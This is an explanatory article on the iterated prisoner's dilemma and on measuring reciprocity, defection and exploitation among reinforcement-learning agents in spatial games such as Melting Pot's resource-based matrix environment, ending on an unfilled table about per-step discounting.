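# The iterated prisoner's dilemma as a test of learned cooperation in spatial environments

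## The repeated prisoner's dilemma and agents that learn by reward

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both do worse if they are both selfish than if they both cooperate. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation studied the game in early 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker then supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997). Biologists and social scientists have since used the repeated version, the iterated prisoner's dilemma, to study how cooperation can last among self-interested players.

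Computer scientists use the same game to test software agents that learn from reward. In one version, agents move around a small world and collect resources that determine how they play when they meet. Researchers want to know whether the agents reciprocate cooperation, always defect, or take advantage of partners who cooperate.

### The game played once

Each player chooses to cooperate (C) or defect (D) without seeing the other's choice. The four possible payoffs are called the temptation T, the reward R, the punishment P and the sucker's payoff S. The values below are conventional.

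| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | both get R = 3 | player gets S = 0, partner gets T = 5 |
| Player defects | player gets T = 5, partner gets S = 0 | both get P = 1 |

Two inequalities define the game: T > R > P > S, and 2R > T + S.

The first produces the dilemma. A player whose partner cooperates scores 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the partner defects, the player scores 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defection therefore dominates, meaning it is the better choice whatever the partner does, and mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by changing alone). Both players would still prefer mutual cooperation, which gives them 3 each.

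The second inequality matters once the game repeats. Two players who take turns exploiting each other average 2.5 a round, which is less than the 3 they would each get from steady cooperation. If the inequality failed, a pair could do better by alternating than by cooperating every round, and the number of cooperative moves would be a poor measure of their combined payoff.

Players may also randomise. If a player cooperates with probability p and the partner with probability q, the player's expected payoff is

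pqR + p(1 − q)S + (1 − p)qT + (1 − p)(1 − q)P.

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) works through a case in which the player cooperates with probability p = 0.5 and the partner with probability q = 0.25. The player earns 1.375 on average, and the partner, who defects more, earns 2.625. Randomising does not remove the dilemma, because under the game's payoffs, switching from certain cooperation to certain defection always raises the player's expected payoff by 1 + q.

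### What repetition adds

When the same two players meet again, a move can depend on what happened before. A strategy is then a rule that assigns an action to every possible history. The number of such rules grows very fast. Nashpy's *The Emergence of Cooperation*, part of the documentation for a game-theory library, counts 32 of them for a game of only two rounds. A handful recur throughout the literature:

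- Always cooperate and always defect ignore the history.
- Tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and afterwards copies the partner's previous move.
- Grim trigger cooperates until the partner defects once, then defects for the rest of the match.
- Grim trigger with k strikes does the same after k defections. One variant, which Axelrod-Python's *Background to Axelrod’s Tournament* gives as an example, counts only three defections in a row.
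- Generous tit-for-tat always answers cooperation with cooperation, and answers a defection with cooperation some fixed fraction of the time.

The k-strike version can be exploited, because a partner who knows the rule can defect k − 1 times without punishment and then cooperate.

Generosity exists because of mistakes. Suppose that a tit-for-tat player's move occasionally comes out wrong. Against another tit-for-tat player, one accidental defection sets off a long chain of retaliation, and over a long match the pair average (R + P + S + T)/4 = 2.25 a round, no better than two players who toss coins. Forgiving some defections breaks the chain, but forgiving too many invites exploitation. Per Molander calculated in 1985 how far a player can safely go: the probability of forgiving should be the smaller of 1 − (T − R)/(R − S) and (R − P)/(T − P). For payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 that is one third.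 (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces the formula but gives the result as 25%, which looks like a slip.)

### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited researchers to submit programs that played the iterated game, and he received 14. Each played 200 rounds against every other program, a copy of itself and a program that moved at random. Tit-for-tat, the simplest entry, won with an average of 504 points a match, compared with the 600 that unbroken mutual cooperation earns. It won again in a second tournament of 63 programs, whose entrants had seen an analysis of the first. Axelrod credited its success to four properties: it is "nice" (never the first to defect), it retaliates, it forgives, and other players can easily understand it.

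Later work suggests that this conclusion is much less general. Rapoport, Seale and Colman (2015), in *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*, point out that tit-for-tat can never outscore its partner in a match. It won on total points by doing tolerably well with many partners. They used the scores from the first tournament to recompute the result as a two-stage contest, with group winners meeting in a final, for all 756,756 ways of forming the groups. Tit-for-tat won 11% of these contests, while another entry won 30%. The original ranking of the eight nice programs had depended largely on two of the programs that were not nice.

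Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the surviving Fortran code of the second tournament running again and repeated the tournament 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won about 63% of the reruns, so Axelrod's result was likely but far from certain. The original field suited tit-for-tat because the programs in it cooperated in 75% of their moves. When Knight and colleagues enlarged the field to 272 strategies, no original entry finished above sixteenth, and automatically trained strategies took eleven of the top sixteen places. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a separate field of 176 strategies, in which tit-for-tat did not win once in 50,000 repetitions.

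A tournament score therefore depends on both the strategy and its opponents. A trained agent's average score over a set of test partners also depends on those partners, so agents may rank differently when tested with others.

### How patient the players must be

Retaliation only deters a player who cares about later rounds. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the player cares about them. A payoff in the next round counts γ times as much as the same payoff in this round. The mathematics is the same if γ is instead the probability that the game continues for another round.

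Take two grim-trigger players first. If both keep cooperating, each earns R in every round, which is worth R/(1 − γ) in total. A player who defects gets T once, then P in every later round, since the partner will never cooperate again. That is worth T + γP/(1 − γ). Cooperating is at least as good when

R/(1 − γ) ≥ T + γP/(1 − γ), which simplifies to γ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = 2/4 = 0.5.

Defection is worth more than cooperation at γ = 0.4 (5.67 versus 5.0), but less at γ = 0.6 (6.5 versus 7.5).

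Tit-for-tat punishes less, so it needs more patience from its partner. Garrido-Merchán treats the best reply to it as a decision problem with two states, because the only thing that matters is which move tit-for-tat will make next, and that is whatever the player did last. A player who starts from cooperation has just three plans worth comparing: cooperate always, defect always, or alternate between defecting and cooperating. Defecting always fails to pay under the same condition as before, γ ≥ 0.5. Alternating earns T, S, T, S and so on, worth (T + γS)/(1 − γ²), and fails to pay when

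R/(1 − γ) ≥ (T + γS)/(1 − γ²), which simplifies to γ ≥ (T − R)/(R − S) = 2/3.

Both conditions must hold, so the threshold is the larger of the two values, max[(T − R)/(T − P), (T − R)/(R − S)], or about 0.67. At γ = 0.6, the alternating plan is worth 7.81 and cooperating is worth 7.5, so tit-for-tat is not a best reply to itself. At γ = 0.8, cooperating is worth more, at 15.0 compared with 13.89 for alternating.

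These thresholds are easy to overlook when designing an experiment. Garrido-Merchán notes that a study that finds defection at γ = 0.4 and cooperation at γ = 0.6 may have measured the threshold and shown little about the training method. Here γ is the discount applied per round, however long a round takes.

Being above the threshold doesn't guarantee cooperation, because two players who always defect are in equilibrium at every value of γ. According to a family of results known as the folk theorem, players who are patient enough can get almost any pair of average payoffs in some equilibrium, provided the game can produce that pair and it gives each player more than 1. The theory doesn't determine which equilibrium a pair of learning agents will reach, so people run experiments to find out.

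### When the players know which round is last

Everything above assumes that another round may always follow. If both players instead know that the match will last exactly 200 rounds, both defect in round 200, because with no later round to affect, it is equivalent to a one-shot game. Their choices in round 199 then cannot affect round 200, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. This argument, called backward induction, needs only a known upper limit on the number of rounds, provided that the players are rational and each knows the other to be.

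People rarely behave this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that in long matches of known length, they tend to play much as they do in matches of unknown length until the last few rounds. Players still have an incentive to defect at the end, however. Axelrod announced the length of matches in his first tournament and concealed it in his second. An agent trained on matches of fixed length can also learn to defect near the end if it can tell when the end is close, and a tester who looks only at the final rounds could mistake this for a general tendency to defect.

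### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and gets a numerical reward. The agent's policy is its rule for turning what it has observed into an action or probabilities over actions. In the systems discussed here, a neural network computes the policy. The return is the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step, which gives r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …. At γ = 0.9, a payoff of 3 in every round forever gives a return of 30.

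Training changes the policy to raise the expected return. Some methods estimate each action's return and pick the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the policy directly, making actions that led to high returns more likely. Neither kind has a built-in concept of cooperation, so an agent that ends up cooperating does so because cooperation led to higher returns during training.

Often the agent sees only part of the situation. *Towards Cooperation in Sequential Prisoner's Dilemmas* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) discusses a two-dimensional game, Fruit Gathering, in which an agent sees an image of its surroundings but cannot directly observe its partner's actions, so it has to infer from movements whether the partner is cooperating. Memory is important under such partial observation because an agent that retains nothing from earlier steps cannot reciprocate an act it no longer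 sees. Designers commonly use a recurrent network, which carries a summary of past observations from one step to the next.

The partner is a harder problem because the standard theory of reinforcement learning assumes an environment with fixed rules, in which the same action in the same state always has the same probabilities of leading to each result. A partner with a fixed strategy fits that assumption, as the two-state problem for tit-for-tat shows, but a partner who is also learning violates it. This happens whenever two agents train together, including in self-play, where an agent trains against copies of itself. An action that earned a high reward early in training may earn a low one later because the partner has changed, and Wang and colleagues note that stored experience can go out of date and mislead the learner. A naive learner is an agent that improves its own return as though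 its partner were a fixed part of the environment.

Early in training, a naive learner's partner moves more or less at random, regardless of what the learner did before. The best reply to such a partner is to defect every time, so both agents tend to learn to defect before either learns to respond in a way that would make cooperation worthwhile. Once both defect, an agent that cooperates alone gets 0 instead of 1.

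### Four behaviours that a test must tell apart

Reciprocity means cooperating more with a partner because that partner cooperated, and less because it defected. Unconditional cooperation and unconditional defection pay no attention to the partner. Exploitation means earning more than mutual cooperation pays, at the expense of a partner that goes on cooperating. (One special form, extortion, also makes cooperation the partner's best reply.)

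The last two behaviours overlap, because an unconditional defector exploits any partner who tolerates defection. A selective exploiter, which defects only against such partners, is more interesting. The table shows six rounds of each behaviour against three partners, with the agent's total points. The reciprocator plays tit-for-tat. The selective exploiter defects until its partner first defects, and cooperates from then on.

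| Agent under test | Partner always cooperates | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner plays C C D D C C regardless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocator | C C C C C C (18) | C C C C C C (18) | C C C D D C (15) |
| Unconditional cooperator | C C C C C C (18) | C C C C C C (18) | C C C C C C (12) |
| Unconditional defector | D D D D D D (30) | D D D D D D (10) | D D D D D D (22) |
| Selective exploiter | D D D D D D (30) | D D C C C C (15) | D D D C C C (17) |

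Play against the steady cooperator doesn't distinguish the reciprocator from the unconditional cooperator, or the two defecting agents from each other. Play against tit-for-tat exposes the selective exploiter, but tit-for-tat never defects first, so the reciprocator has nothing to punish. For the same reason, a high rate of cooperation in self-play is weak evidence of reciprocity, because two unconditional cooperators would produce the same record.

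Each agent plays a different sequence of moves against the third partner. Six rounds still aren't enough to identify an agent's strategy, because an agent that always switches to cooperation in round four would make the same moves as the selective exploiter in its last sequence. Points alone would be even less reliable, since the unconditional defector scores highest against the third partner and lowest against tit-for-tat.

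## How the spatial game turns collected resources into payoffs

In the matches described so far, a player makes each move by choosing C or D, but in an embodied matrix game, its strategy at each meeting depends on the resources it has collected. Cooperating therefore takes many steps, and a partner may anticipate or interrupt it.

The best-known embodied prisoner's dilemma is part of Melting Pot, DeepMind's suite of multi-agent games and held-out test partners. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) gives the rules of the two-player version, "Prisoners Dilemma in the matrix: Repeated". *The Matrix*, the documentation for a third-party port to PettingZoo (a common Python interface for multi-agent environments), adds more detail, though a port can differ from DeepMind's code.

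### One episode

The port's map is 23 cells wide and 15 high. Green resources stand for cooperation and red ones for defection. Each player sees only a window around itself that turns with it. Melting Pot's default window is 11 × 11 cells, with nine rows ahead of the player, one behind and five columns to either side. The port gives each player a 40 × 40 pixel picture, which covers only 5 × 5 cells at Melting Pot's scale of eight pixels per cell. A player with the smaller window will see what its partner is collecting much less often, so it's worth checking the picture size before running any test.

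At each step a player can stay still, move in one of four directions, turn left or right, or fire an "interaction beam". Play then goes round in a cycle:

1. Each player starts with an inventory of one cooperate resource and one defect resource.
2. The players move around and collect more of either kind.
3. One player hits the other with the beam. This is an encounter, and it plays the part of one round.
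4. The game compares the two inventories and pays both players.
5. Both players disappear for 5 steps and return with one resource of each kind.

Either player can start an encounter by firing its beam at the other, who can't refuse. Which player fires doesn't affect the payoffs, because the payoff matrix is symmetric. According to *The Matrix*, however, the beam can't start an encounter until both players have collected at least one resource since their last reset, so a player can put off an encounter by collecting nothing. Players can also shoot the resources, each of which disappears after three hits.

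In the port, a collected resource is gone for 10 steps and then has a 2% chance of returning at each step, so the average wait is about 60 steps. But the port also restores all the resources waiting to regrow whenever there are no players on the map, which happens after every encounter in the two-player game, so running out of green resources is a problem only within a single cycle.

An episode lasts at least 1,000 steps, then has a 0.1 chance of ending after each further 100 steps, so the average length is about 2,000 steps. Players can't tell which encounter will be the last, which largely undermines the backward-induction argument. The port imposes a limit of 5,000 steps, but fewer than 2% of episodes would reach it. Agapiou and colleagues report that trained agents usually have more than 50 encounters in an episode, or about one every 40 steps, which matters when choosing a per-step discount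 factor.

### The payoff formula

Suppose that a player holds c cooperate resources and d defect resources. Its strategy is the proportion of each:

v_C = c/(c + d) and v_D = d/(c + d).

Write w_C and w_D for the partner's proportions. The player's reward is r = vᵀAw, where the matrix A has the rows (3, 0) and (5, 1). Multiplied out, this is

r = 3v_Cw_C + 0v_Cw_D + 5v_Dw_C + 1v_Dw_D.

This is the earlier formula for two players who randomise, with proportions of resources in place of probabilities. The game gives each player the expected payoff directly instead of drawing moves at random, so the same two inventories always produce the same rewards.

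Take two players who have each collected five cooperate resources. With the resources they started with, each holds six cooperate and one defect, so v_C = w_C = 6/7 and v_D = w_D = 1/7. Each earns

3 × 36/49 + 5 × 6/49 + 1 × 1/49 = 139/49 ≈ 2.84.

If both players collect five defect resources instead, each earns 69/49 ≈ 1.41. If one player collects five defect resources and the other collects five cooperate resources, the defector earns 204/49 ≈ 4.16 and the cooperator earns 29/49 ≈ 0.59.

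None of these rewards reaches the values in the matrix, because players still hold their starting resources when an encounter begins. The table shows how the rewards change when both players collect more, with each collecting only one kind of resource.

| Resources that each player collects | Both cooperate | Both defect | Defector against cooperator | Cooperator against defector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
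| 1 | 2.56 | 1.89 | 3.11 | 1.44 |
| 5 | 2.84 | 1.41 | 4.16 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 2.91 | 1.24 | 4.51 | 0.34 |
| No limit | 3 | 1 | 5 | 0 |

The first few resources a player collects change its strategy the most. A player that has collected one cooperate resource plays cooperate with a weight of 2/3. Five resources raise the weight to 0.86, and another five raise it only to 0.92.

Players can meet after collecting different amounts. Suppose one has picked up five cooperate resources when it meets a partner that has picked up only one, also a cooperate resource. The partner still has a third of its weight on defection, so it earns 3.19 while the other player earns 2.24. These payoffs are the same whether the partner was slow or fired early on purpose. A tester who classified the partner by its reward alone could easily mistake a cooperator that hadn't finished collecting for an exploiter.

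The two players' rewards in an encounter differ by 5(v_D − w_D), so the player whose inventory has the larger proportion of defect resources always earns more.

### What a player can find out about its partner

Reciprocity requires some information about what the partner did. In the ordinary repeated game, each player learns the other's last move. In Melting Pot, players can see their own inventories but not each other's, so they have to get this information another way.

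If the partner is inside a player's viewing window, the player may see which resources the partner collects and can respond before the encounter. For example, it can switch to red resources if it sees its partner collecting red. This isn't possible in the one-shot game. It also makes the records harder to interpret, because two players who both defect at an encounter may look as though they chose independently when one of them was retaliating.

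It can also work backwards from its own reward. Since w_D = 1 − w_C, the payoff formula has only one unknown, and solving for it gives

w_C = (r − v_D)/(3v_C + 4v_D).

Suppose a player has collected five cooperate resources and earns 0.592. The partner's cooperate share is then w_C = (0.592 − 0.143)/3.143 ≈ 1/7, the share of a partner who has collected five defect resources. If the player had earned 2.84, w_C would be about 6/7. The denominator always lies between 3 and 4, so exactly one value of w_C fits each payoff.

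The answer gives the partner's proportions but not how much it collected. A value of 1/3 fits both a partner that picked up only one defect resource, with an inventory of (1, 2), and one that picked up one cooperate and three defect resources, with an inventory of (2, 4). The calculation also comes too late to affect the encounter that produced the reward. To use the result, the player has to remember it while off the map and while collecting resources for the next encounter.

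A neural network needs the right inputs to learn this arithmetic, and may not learn it even then. *The Matrix* lists four observations for each player: the picture, the player's own inventory, whether its beam is ready, and a two-by-two table called "INTERACTION_INVENTORIES". The reward isn't one of them, so an agent's designer would have to feed the last reward into the network separately.

The two-by-two table may make the calculation unnecessary, because its name and shape suggest that it gives both players' inventories at an encounter. That would be consistent with the rule in Melting Pot 2.0, since partners' inventories would still be hidden during collection. If so, an agent that receives the table learns its partner's exact mix after each encounter, whereas an agent that receives only the picture and its own inventory has to infer it. The second agent faces a much harder test of reciprocity,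 even though the payoffs are identical, so comparing results requires knowing which observations each agent had.

### How the rules have changed

Alexander Vezhnevets and colleagues introduced the mechanism in 2020, in a two-player game of rock, paper, scissors. Each player started with one resource of each kind, gathered more, and could then challenge the other. The window was 5 × 5 cells.

Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, applied the mechanism to the prisoner's dilemma, with eight players on the map. The 2022 release changed almost every rule that affects payment:

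| | 2021 release | 2022 two-player game |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 8 | 2 |
| Payoffs (T, R, P, S) | 4, 3, 1, 0 | 5, 3, 1, 0 |
| Starting inventory | Empty by default | One of each resource |
| After an encounter | Lower earner leaves for 200 steps | Both players leave for 5 steps |
| Inventories afterwards | Lower earner's resets, higher earner keeps its own | Both reset |
| Episode length | 1,000 steps | At least 1,000 steps, then a random ending |

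Players in the 2021 game start with an empty inventory, so holding a single resource fully commits a player to one strategy. One green resource gives v_C = 1, and collecting four more green ones doesn't change that. When each player collects five resources of a single kind, a player earns exactly 3, 1, 4 or 0, depending on the pairing, compared with 2.84, 1.41, 4.16 or 0.59 in the 2022 game.

In the 2021 game, the player who earns less in an encounter has to leave the map, a penalty that doesn't appear in the payoff matrix. That player is always the more cooperative one, so a cooperator who meets a defector gets nothing and then misses a fifth of the episode, while the defector keeps its resources and can go on to meet somebody else. Even two equally committed cooperators are treated differently, because Leibo and colleagues resolved ties in favour of the player who fired, and the other had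 to leave. Firing first was therefore valuable in itself, whereas in the 2022 game it is useful only for catching a partner before it has finished collecting.

The long removals also left little room for reciprocity. Leibo and colleagues describe an episode as typically having four "rounds", in which players return to the map at about the same time and begin collecting again. A player might have several encounters in a round if it kept winning, but with seven possible partners it could easily meet any one of them only once or twice. In the 2022 two-player game, the same pair meets dozens of times. (The 2022 release also has an eight-player version, called "Arena", in which both players leave for 50 steps after an encounter.)

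For these reasons, an agent that cooperates in one release and defects in the other hasn't necessarily learned anything different about its partners. Even without the removals, the lower temptation payoff of 4 makes cooperation easier to sustain, because the discount factor needed to keep two tit-for-tat players cooperating falls from about 0.67 to 0.33.

### Computing time and comparability

Training agents in the spatial game takes a lot of computation because each encounter lasts many steps. Agapiou and colleagues trained every agent for a billion steps. For the two-player game, they trained five agents at a time and repeated this three times for each learning method, for a total of 15 billion steps of agent experience per method. At 40 steps per encounter, a billion steps contains about 25 million encounters. An agent could play that many rounds of the ordinary matrix game in 25 million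 steps.

Hardware is another constraint. In Agapiou and colleagues' setup, the game ran on ordinary processors (CPUs) and the neural networks on TPUs, Google's machine-learning chips, so the system had to keep passing data between them. Other researchers have written smaller versions in JAX, a Python library that compiles numerical code for GPUs and TPUs, so the game and the learning agent can run on the same chip, with many copies of the game in parallel. STORM, in the JaxMARL library, is one example.

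Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, used another, called "IPD in the Matrix", to study opponent shaping, in which an agent learns to influence its partner's learning for its own benefit. These methods need a great deal of experience because the partner has to be trained repeatedly. Khan and colleagues estimate that the game's state space is about 30 times as large as that of the environments in which researchers had previously tested such methods. They report averages over 100 random seeds, while Agapiou and colleagues averaged over three runs.

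Scores in a faster version of the game mean something different. In one pairing of naive learners, Khan and colleagues found that each agent earned 5.56 per episode. Two agents in the 2022 Melting Pot game would each earn more than 50 by defecting in each of 50 encounters, so their higher scores would not be evidence of more cooperation. Dividing by the number of encounters would put the two scores on a more similar scale, but the comparison would still depend on the payoff matrix, the starting inventories and what each agent could see.

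An experimenter who wants to compare agents with published Melting Pot scores, or test them against its held-out partners, more or less has to use the original game. Setting it up takes some work because Google DeepMind's *dm-meltingpot* package depends on a separate game engine, DeepMind Lab2D, which users have to build from source if no ready-made version exists for their system. According to Farama Foundation's *Melting Pot* page, which offers wrappers that connect the games to PettingZoo, Melting Pot doesn't support Windows. For early experiments with a new training method, a JAX version allows many more repetitions with the same amount of computing, and the experimenter can save the original game for the agents that seem worth testing further.

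## Checking that the spatial game is still a prisoner's dilemma

An agent in the spatial game chooses steps, turns and beam shots rather than choosing directly from the payoff matrix, and training raises its total reward over an episode. That total depends on what the agent collects, how quickly it collects resources and how often it meets its partner. So the game as a whole may not be a prisoner's dilemma even if the matrix is. An experimenter has to measure what cooperating and defecting earn, because if cooperation earns less for everyone, defection shouldn't be counted as a failure to cooperate.

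### Measuring the payoffs

The standard check comes from Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, who treated cooperation and defection as properties of whole policies. The experimenter chooses a cooperative policy and a defecting policy, plays them against each other in every pairing, and averages the returns:

- R is what the cooperative policy earns against another cooperative policy.
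- T is what the defecting policy earns against a cooperative one.
- S is what the cooperative policy earns against a defecting one.
- P is what the defecting policy earns against another defecting policy.

These four averages make up the empirical payoff matrix. It describes a simpler game in which each player picks one of the two policies before the episode and follows it to the end. The game is a social dilemma if R > P, R > S and 2R > T + S, and if players have a motive to defect, which can be "greed" (T > R), "fear" (P > S) or both.

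A prisoner's dilemma involves both greed and fear. A game with only greed is Chicken, in which mutual defection is the worst outcome, and a game with only fear is a Stag Hunt, in which a player should defect only if it expects its partner to defect. Wang and colleagues define a stricter "sequential prisoner's dilemma" that requires both motives, which is the right standard here.

A sequential social dilemma consists of a Markov game (one in which the players' actions change a shared state from step to step), a set of cooperative policies and a set of defecting policies, with no policy in both sets. From at least one state, a policy from each set must produce payoffs that satisfy the inequalities. Each payoff is an expected discounted return from that state.

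This requirement is weak because a game can pass with one pair of policies and fail with another. Experimenters who claim that a game is a prisoner's dilemma should therefore report which policies they used.

The two sets can leave some policies out. Leibo and colleagues suggest measuring behaviour on a continuous scale and setting a threshold for each set, with a gap in between. In the spatial game, the obvious measure is the cooperate share of a player's inventory at an encounter. Suppose a player counts as a cooperator above 0.7 and a defector below 0.3. In the 2022 Melting Pot game, a player that collects five green resources has a share of 0.86, so it is a cooperator, and one that collects five red resources has a share of 0.14, so it is a defector. A player that collects one green resource and fires has a share of 0.67, so it belongs to neither set.

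### Choosing the two policies

Leibo and colleagues trained agents under different conditions to get cooperating and defecting policies. In one of their games, Gathering, players collect apples and can temporarily remove each other with a beam. They took cooperators from settings with plentiful apples and short removals, and defectors from settings with scarce apples and long removals. They then drew policies from each set, played an episode, added the rewards to the matching cells of the matrix, and repeated this until the averages settled.

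Most of the Gathering settings that qualified as social dilemmas were prisoner's dilemmas. In the other game, Wolfpack, two players hunt a prey. The same procedure found all three kinds of dilemma there, along with some settings that weren't dilemmas. The settings differed only in a couple of parameters, such as the bonus for hunting together, so an experimenter who changes a game's parameters should repeat the check.

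Changing the agents' rewards is often easier than changing the environment. Wang and colleagues trained agents on their own reward plus a fraction a of their partner's. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent facing a cooperator then gets 3 + 3a for cooperating and 5 for defecting. An agent facing a defector gets 5a for cooperating and 1 + a for defecting. Cooperation is better in both cases once a is above 2/3, so training with a = 1 should produce a cooperative policy and training with a = 0 a selfish one. A short script that walks to the nearest green or red resources may be enough to replace a trained policy.

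The cooperative policy has to cooperate unconditionally. Suppose an experimenter uses tit-for-tat instead and plays six rounds of the ordinary game. Two tit-for-tat players earn 18 each, two defectors earn 6 each, and a defector playing against tit-for-tat earns 10 while its opponent earns 5. T is now smaller than R, so greed no longer gives a player a reason to defect, and the matrix is a Stag Hunt even though every round was a prisoner's dilemma. Instead of measuring the underlying dilemma, the experimenter would have measured the effect of retaliation on the payoffs, and retaliation is what makes cooperation possible in the repeated game.

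### Players with unequal payoffs

The 2017 definition assumes that both players earn the same in the same position. In practice, one player may see further, start nearer the resources or move more efficiently. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, restate the definition with a separate T, R, P and S for each player, and require the inequalities to hold for each. They call the dilemma asymmetric if any of the four payoffs differs between players.

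Their example is a pair of prisoners, one of whom has a previous conviction that adds five years to every sentence. Payoffs are years in prison, counted as negative numbers:

| | T | R | P | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First prisoner | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Second prisoner | −5 | −6 | −7 | −8 |
| Either prisoner, rescaled | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |

Both prisoners face the same dilemma, but their payoffs are on different scales. When the second prisoner exploits the first, the second gets −5 and the first gets −3, so anyone comparing raw scores would mistake the first for the exploiter. Demir and colleagues rescale each player's payoffs to run from 0 for that player's worst outcome to 1 for the best, which makes the two players' payoffs identical.

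The same mistake is possible when a fast agent plays a slow one. An experimenter can guard against it by estimating the four payoffs separately for each player and swapping their starting positions between episodes. The two players' estimates will always differ slightly by chance, so a small difference isn't evidence of asymmetry. The condition 2R > T + S needs the most data, since it combines three estimates. If all three are independent and equally noisy, the standard error of 2R − T − S is about 2.4 times that of a single payoff.

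### Defection still dominates at each encounter

A single encounter in the spatial game is still a prisoner's dilemma. As with randomised moves, switching from full cooperation to full defection always raises the player's payoff. The gain is (5w_C + w_D) − 3w_C = 2w_C + w_D, where w_C and w_D are the partner's cooperate and defect shares, so it lies between 1 and 2. A partial switch earns a proportional part of this gain. In the 2022 game, collecting five red resources instead of five green ones moves the player's own defect share from 1/7 to 6/7. This earns 5/7 of the full gain, which is 1.33 against a partner with five green resources and 0.82 against a partner with five red ones. In the 2021 release, where T is 4, a full switch gains exactly 1 against any partner.

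The other condition, 2R > T + S, also holds for players who have only partly committed themselves. When each player has collected one resource, 2R is 5.11 and T + S is 4.56. When each has collected five, the values are 5.67 and 4.76.

### What changes when players have to move

The dilemma between encounters is less secure, because players have to spend time and skill on carrying out a strategy.

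An agent in the ordinary game only has to learn whether to cooperate, but in the spatial game it also has to learn how to find the green resources, reach them and hit its partner with the beam. One strategy may be harder to carry out than the other, and the payoff matrix doesn't show this. Leibo and colleagues found that larger neural networks made agents defect more in Gathering, because defecting involves aiming at a rival, which is difficult. Larger networks made agents defect less in Wolfpack, because cooperating involves hunting together, which is also difficult. In Melting Pot, collecting red and green resources takes the same movements, so the two strategies should be equally hard to learn if the map places both kinds at similar distances.

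Players can also cooperate partially, so a player's average cooperate share may not reveal how they played each encounter. Suppose two players both average 0.5. If they collect equal amounts of each resource for every encounter, they each earn 2.25 per encounter. If they alternate between full cooperation and full defection, they average 2 when they make the same choice each time and 2.5 when they make opposite choices. An experimenter needs the inventories from every encounter to distinguish these cases.

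A player can only collect what is still on the map. Khan and colleagues describe a trained agent that took most of the defect resources early on, leaving mainly cooperate resources for its partner. The partner's inventory then looked cooperative partly because the partner had little choice. It therefore helps to record which resources were available as well as which ones each player took.

Leibo and colleagues call the players' choices "quasi-simultaneous" because each player can react to what it sees the other doing before they meet. This doesn't affect the payoff check if both test policies ignore their partner. But a trained policy that reacts to its partner may collect green in one pairing and red in another, and its returns will then mix the payoffs from both choices.

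Finally, a more skilful agent earns more from the same strategy because it wastes fewer steps and so has more encounters in an episode. This effect can be large, and return alone isn't enough to distinguish it from a difference in cooperation.

### When speed pays more than cooperation

Committing to a strategy takes time in the 2022 game because of the starting resources. Suppose each encounter takes 10 steps for finding the partner, firing and waiting to return, plus 3 steps for each resource a player collects.

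| Both players collect | Reward per encounter | Steps per encounter | Reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five cooperate resources | 2.84 | 25 | 0.113 |
| One defect resource | 1.89 | 13 | 0.145 |
| One cooperate resource | 2.56 | 13 | 0.197 |

Over 2,000 steps, the two hurried defectors would earn about 291 each, more than the roughly 227 each that the careful cooperators would earn. The hurried cooperators would earn about 393 each, so mutual cooperation still earns more than mutual defection when the players move at the same pace.

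This can be enough to make the payoff check fail. Suppose that the cooperative policy collects five resources while the defecting policy collects one and fires. When the two meet, the cooperator has also had time to collect only one. The payoffs per step are then as follows:

| Policies tested | T | R | P | S | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both collect one resource | 0.239 | 0.197 | 0.145 | 0.111 | Prisoner's dilemma |
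| Both collect five | 0.167 | 0.113 | 0.056 | 0.024 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Cooperator aims for five, defector for one | 0.239 | 0.113 | 0.145 | 0.111 | Fails R > P and 2R > T + S |

In the last row, both players do better under mutual defection than under mutual cooperation. The payoff matrix is the same in all three rows, and only the difference in pace changes the result.

How much this matters depends on the map. If finding the partner, firing and returning took 25 steps instead of 10, the careful cooperators would earn 0.071 per step and the hurried defectors 0.067, which restores the usual order. The defectors earn more whenever collecting a resource takes more than about 14% of the time spent on everything else. These step counts are assumptions, so an experimenter should time the actual agents.

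The problem arises because players in Khan and colleagues' version start with nothing, as in the 2021 release, so they have no reason to spend time collecting more than one resource. With the same assumed times, two players who each collect one green resource would earn 0.231 per step, and two who each collect one red resource would earn 0.077. Khan and colleagues chose empty inventories partly to make it easier for agents to play pure strategies.

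Pace also affects how to interpret a trained agent's behaviour. An agent that fires after collecting one red resource has a cooperate share of 0.33, while an agent that collects five has a share of 0.14. The first may look less hostile only because it has learned that waiting reduces its reward.

### How much the next encounter counts

The discount thresholds for sustaining cooperation, 0.5 for grim trigger and 0.67 for tit-for-tat, apply per encounter, but reinforcement learning usually discounts per step. If encounters are k steps apart and the discount factor is γ per step, the discount factor per encounter is γ^k.

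A common choice is γ = 0.99. Leibo and colleagues used it as their default in 2017, and Leibo and colleagues used it for all their agents in the 2021 Melting Pot release. It sounds patient, but it adds up quickly:

| Steps between encounters | Discount per encounter | Grim trigger sustains cooperation | Tit-for-tat sustains cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
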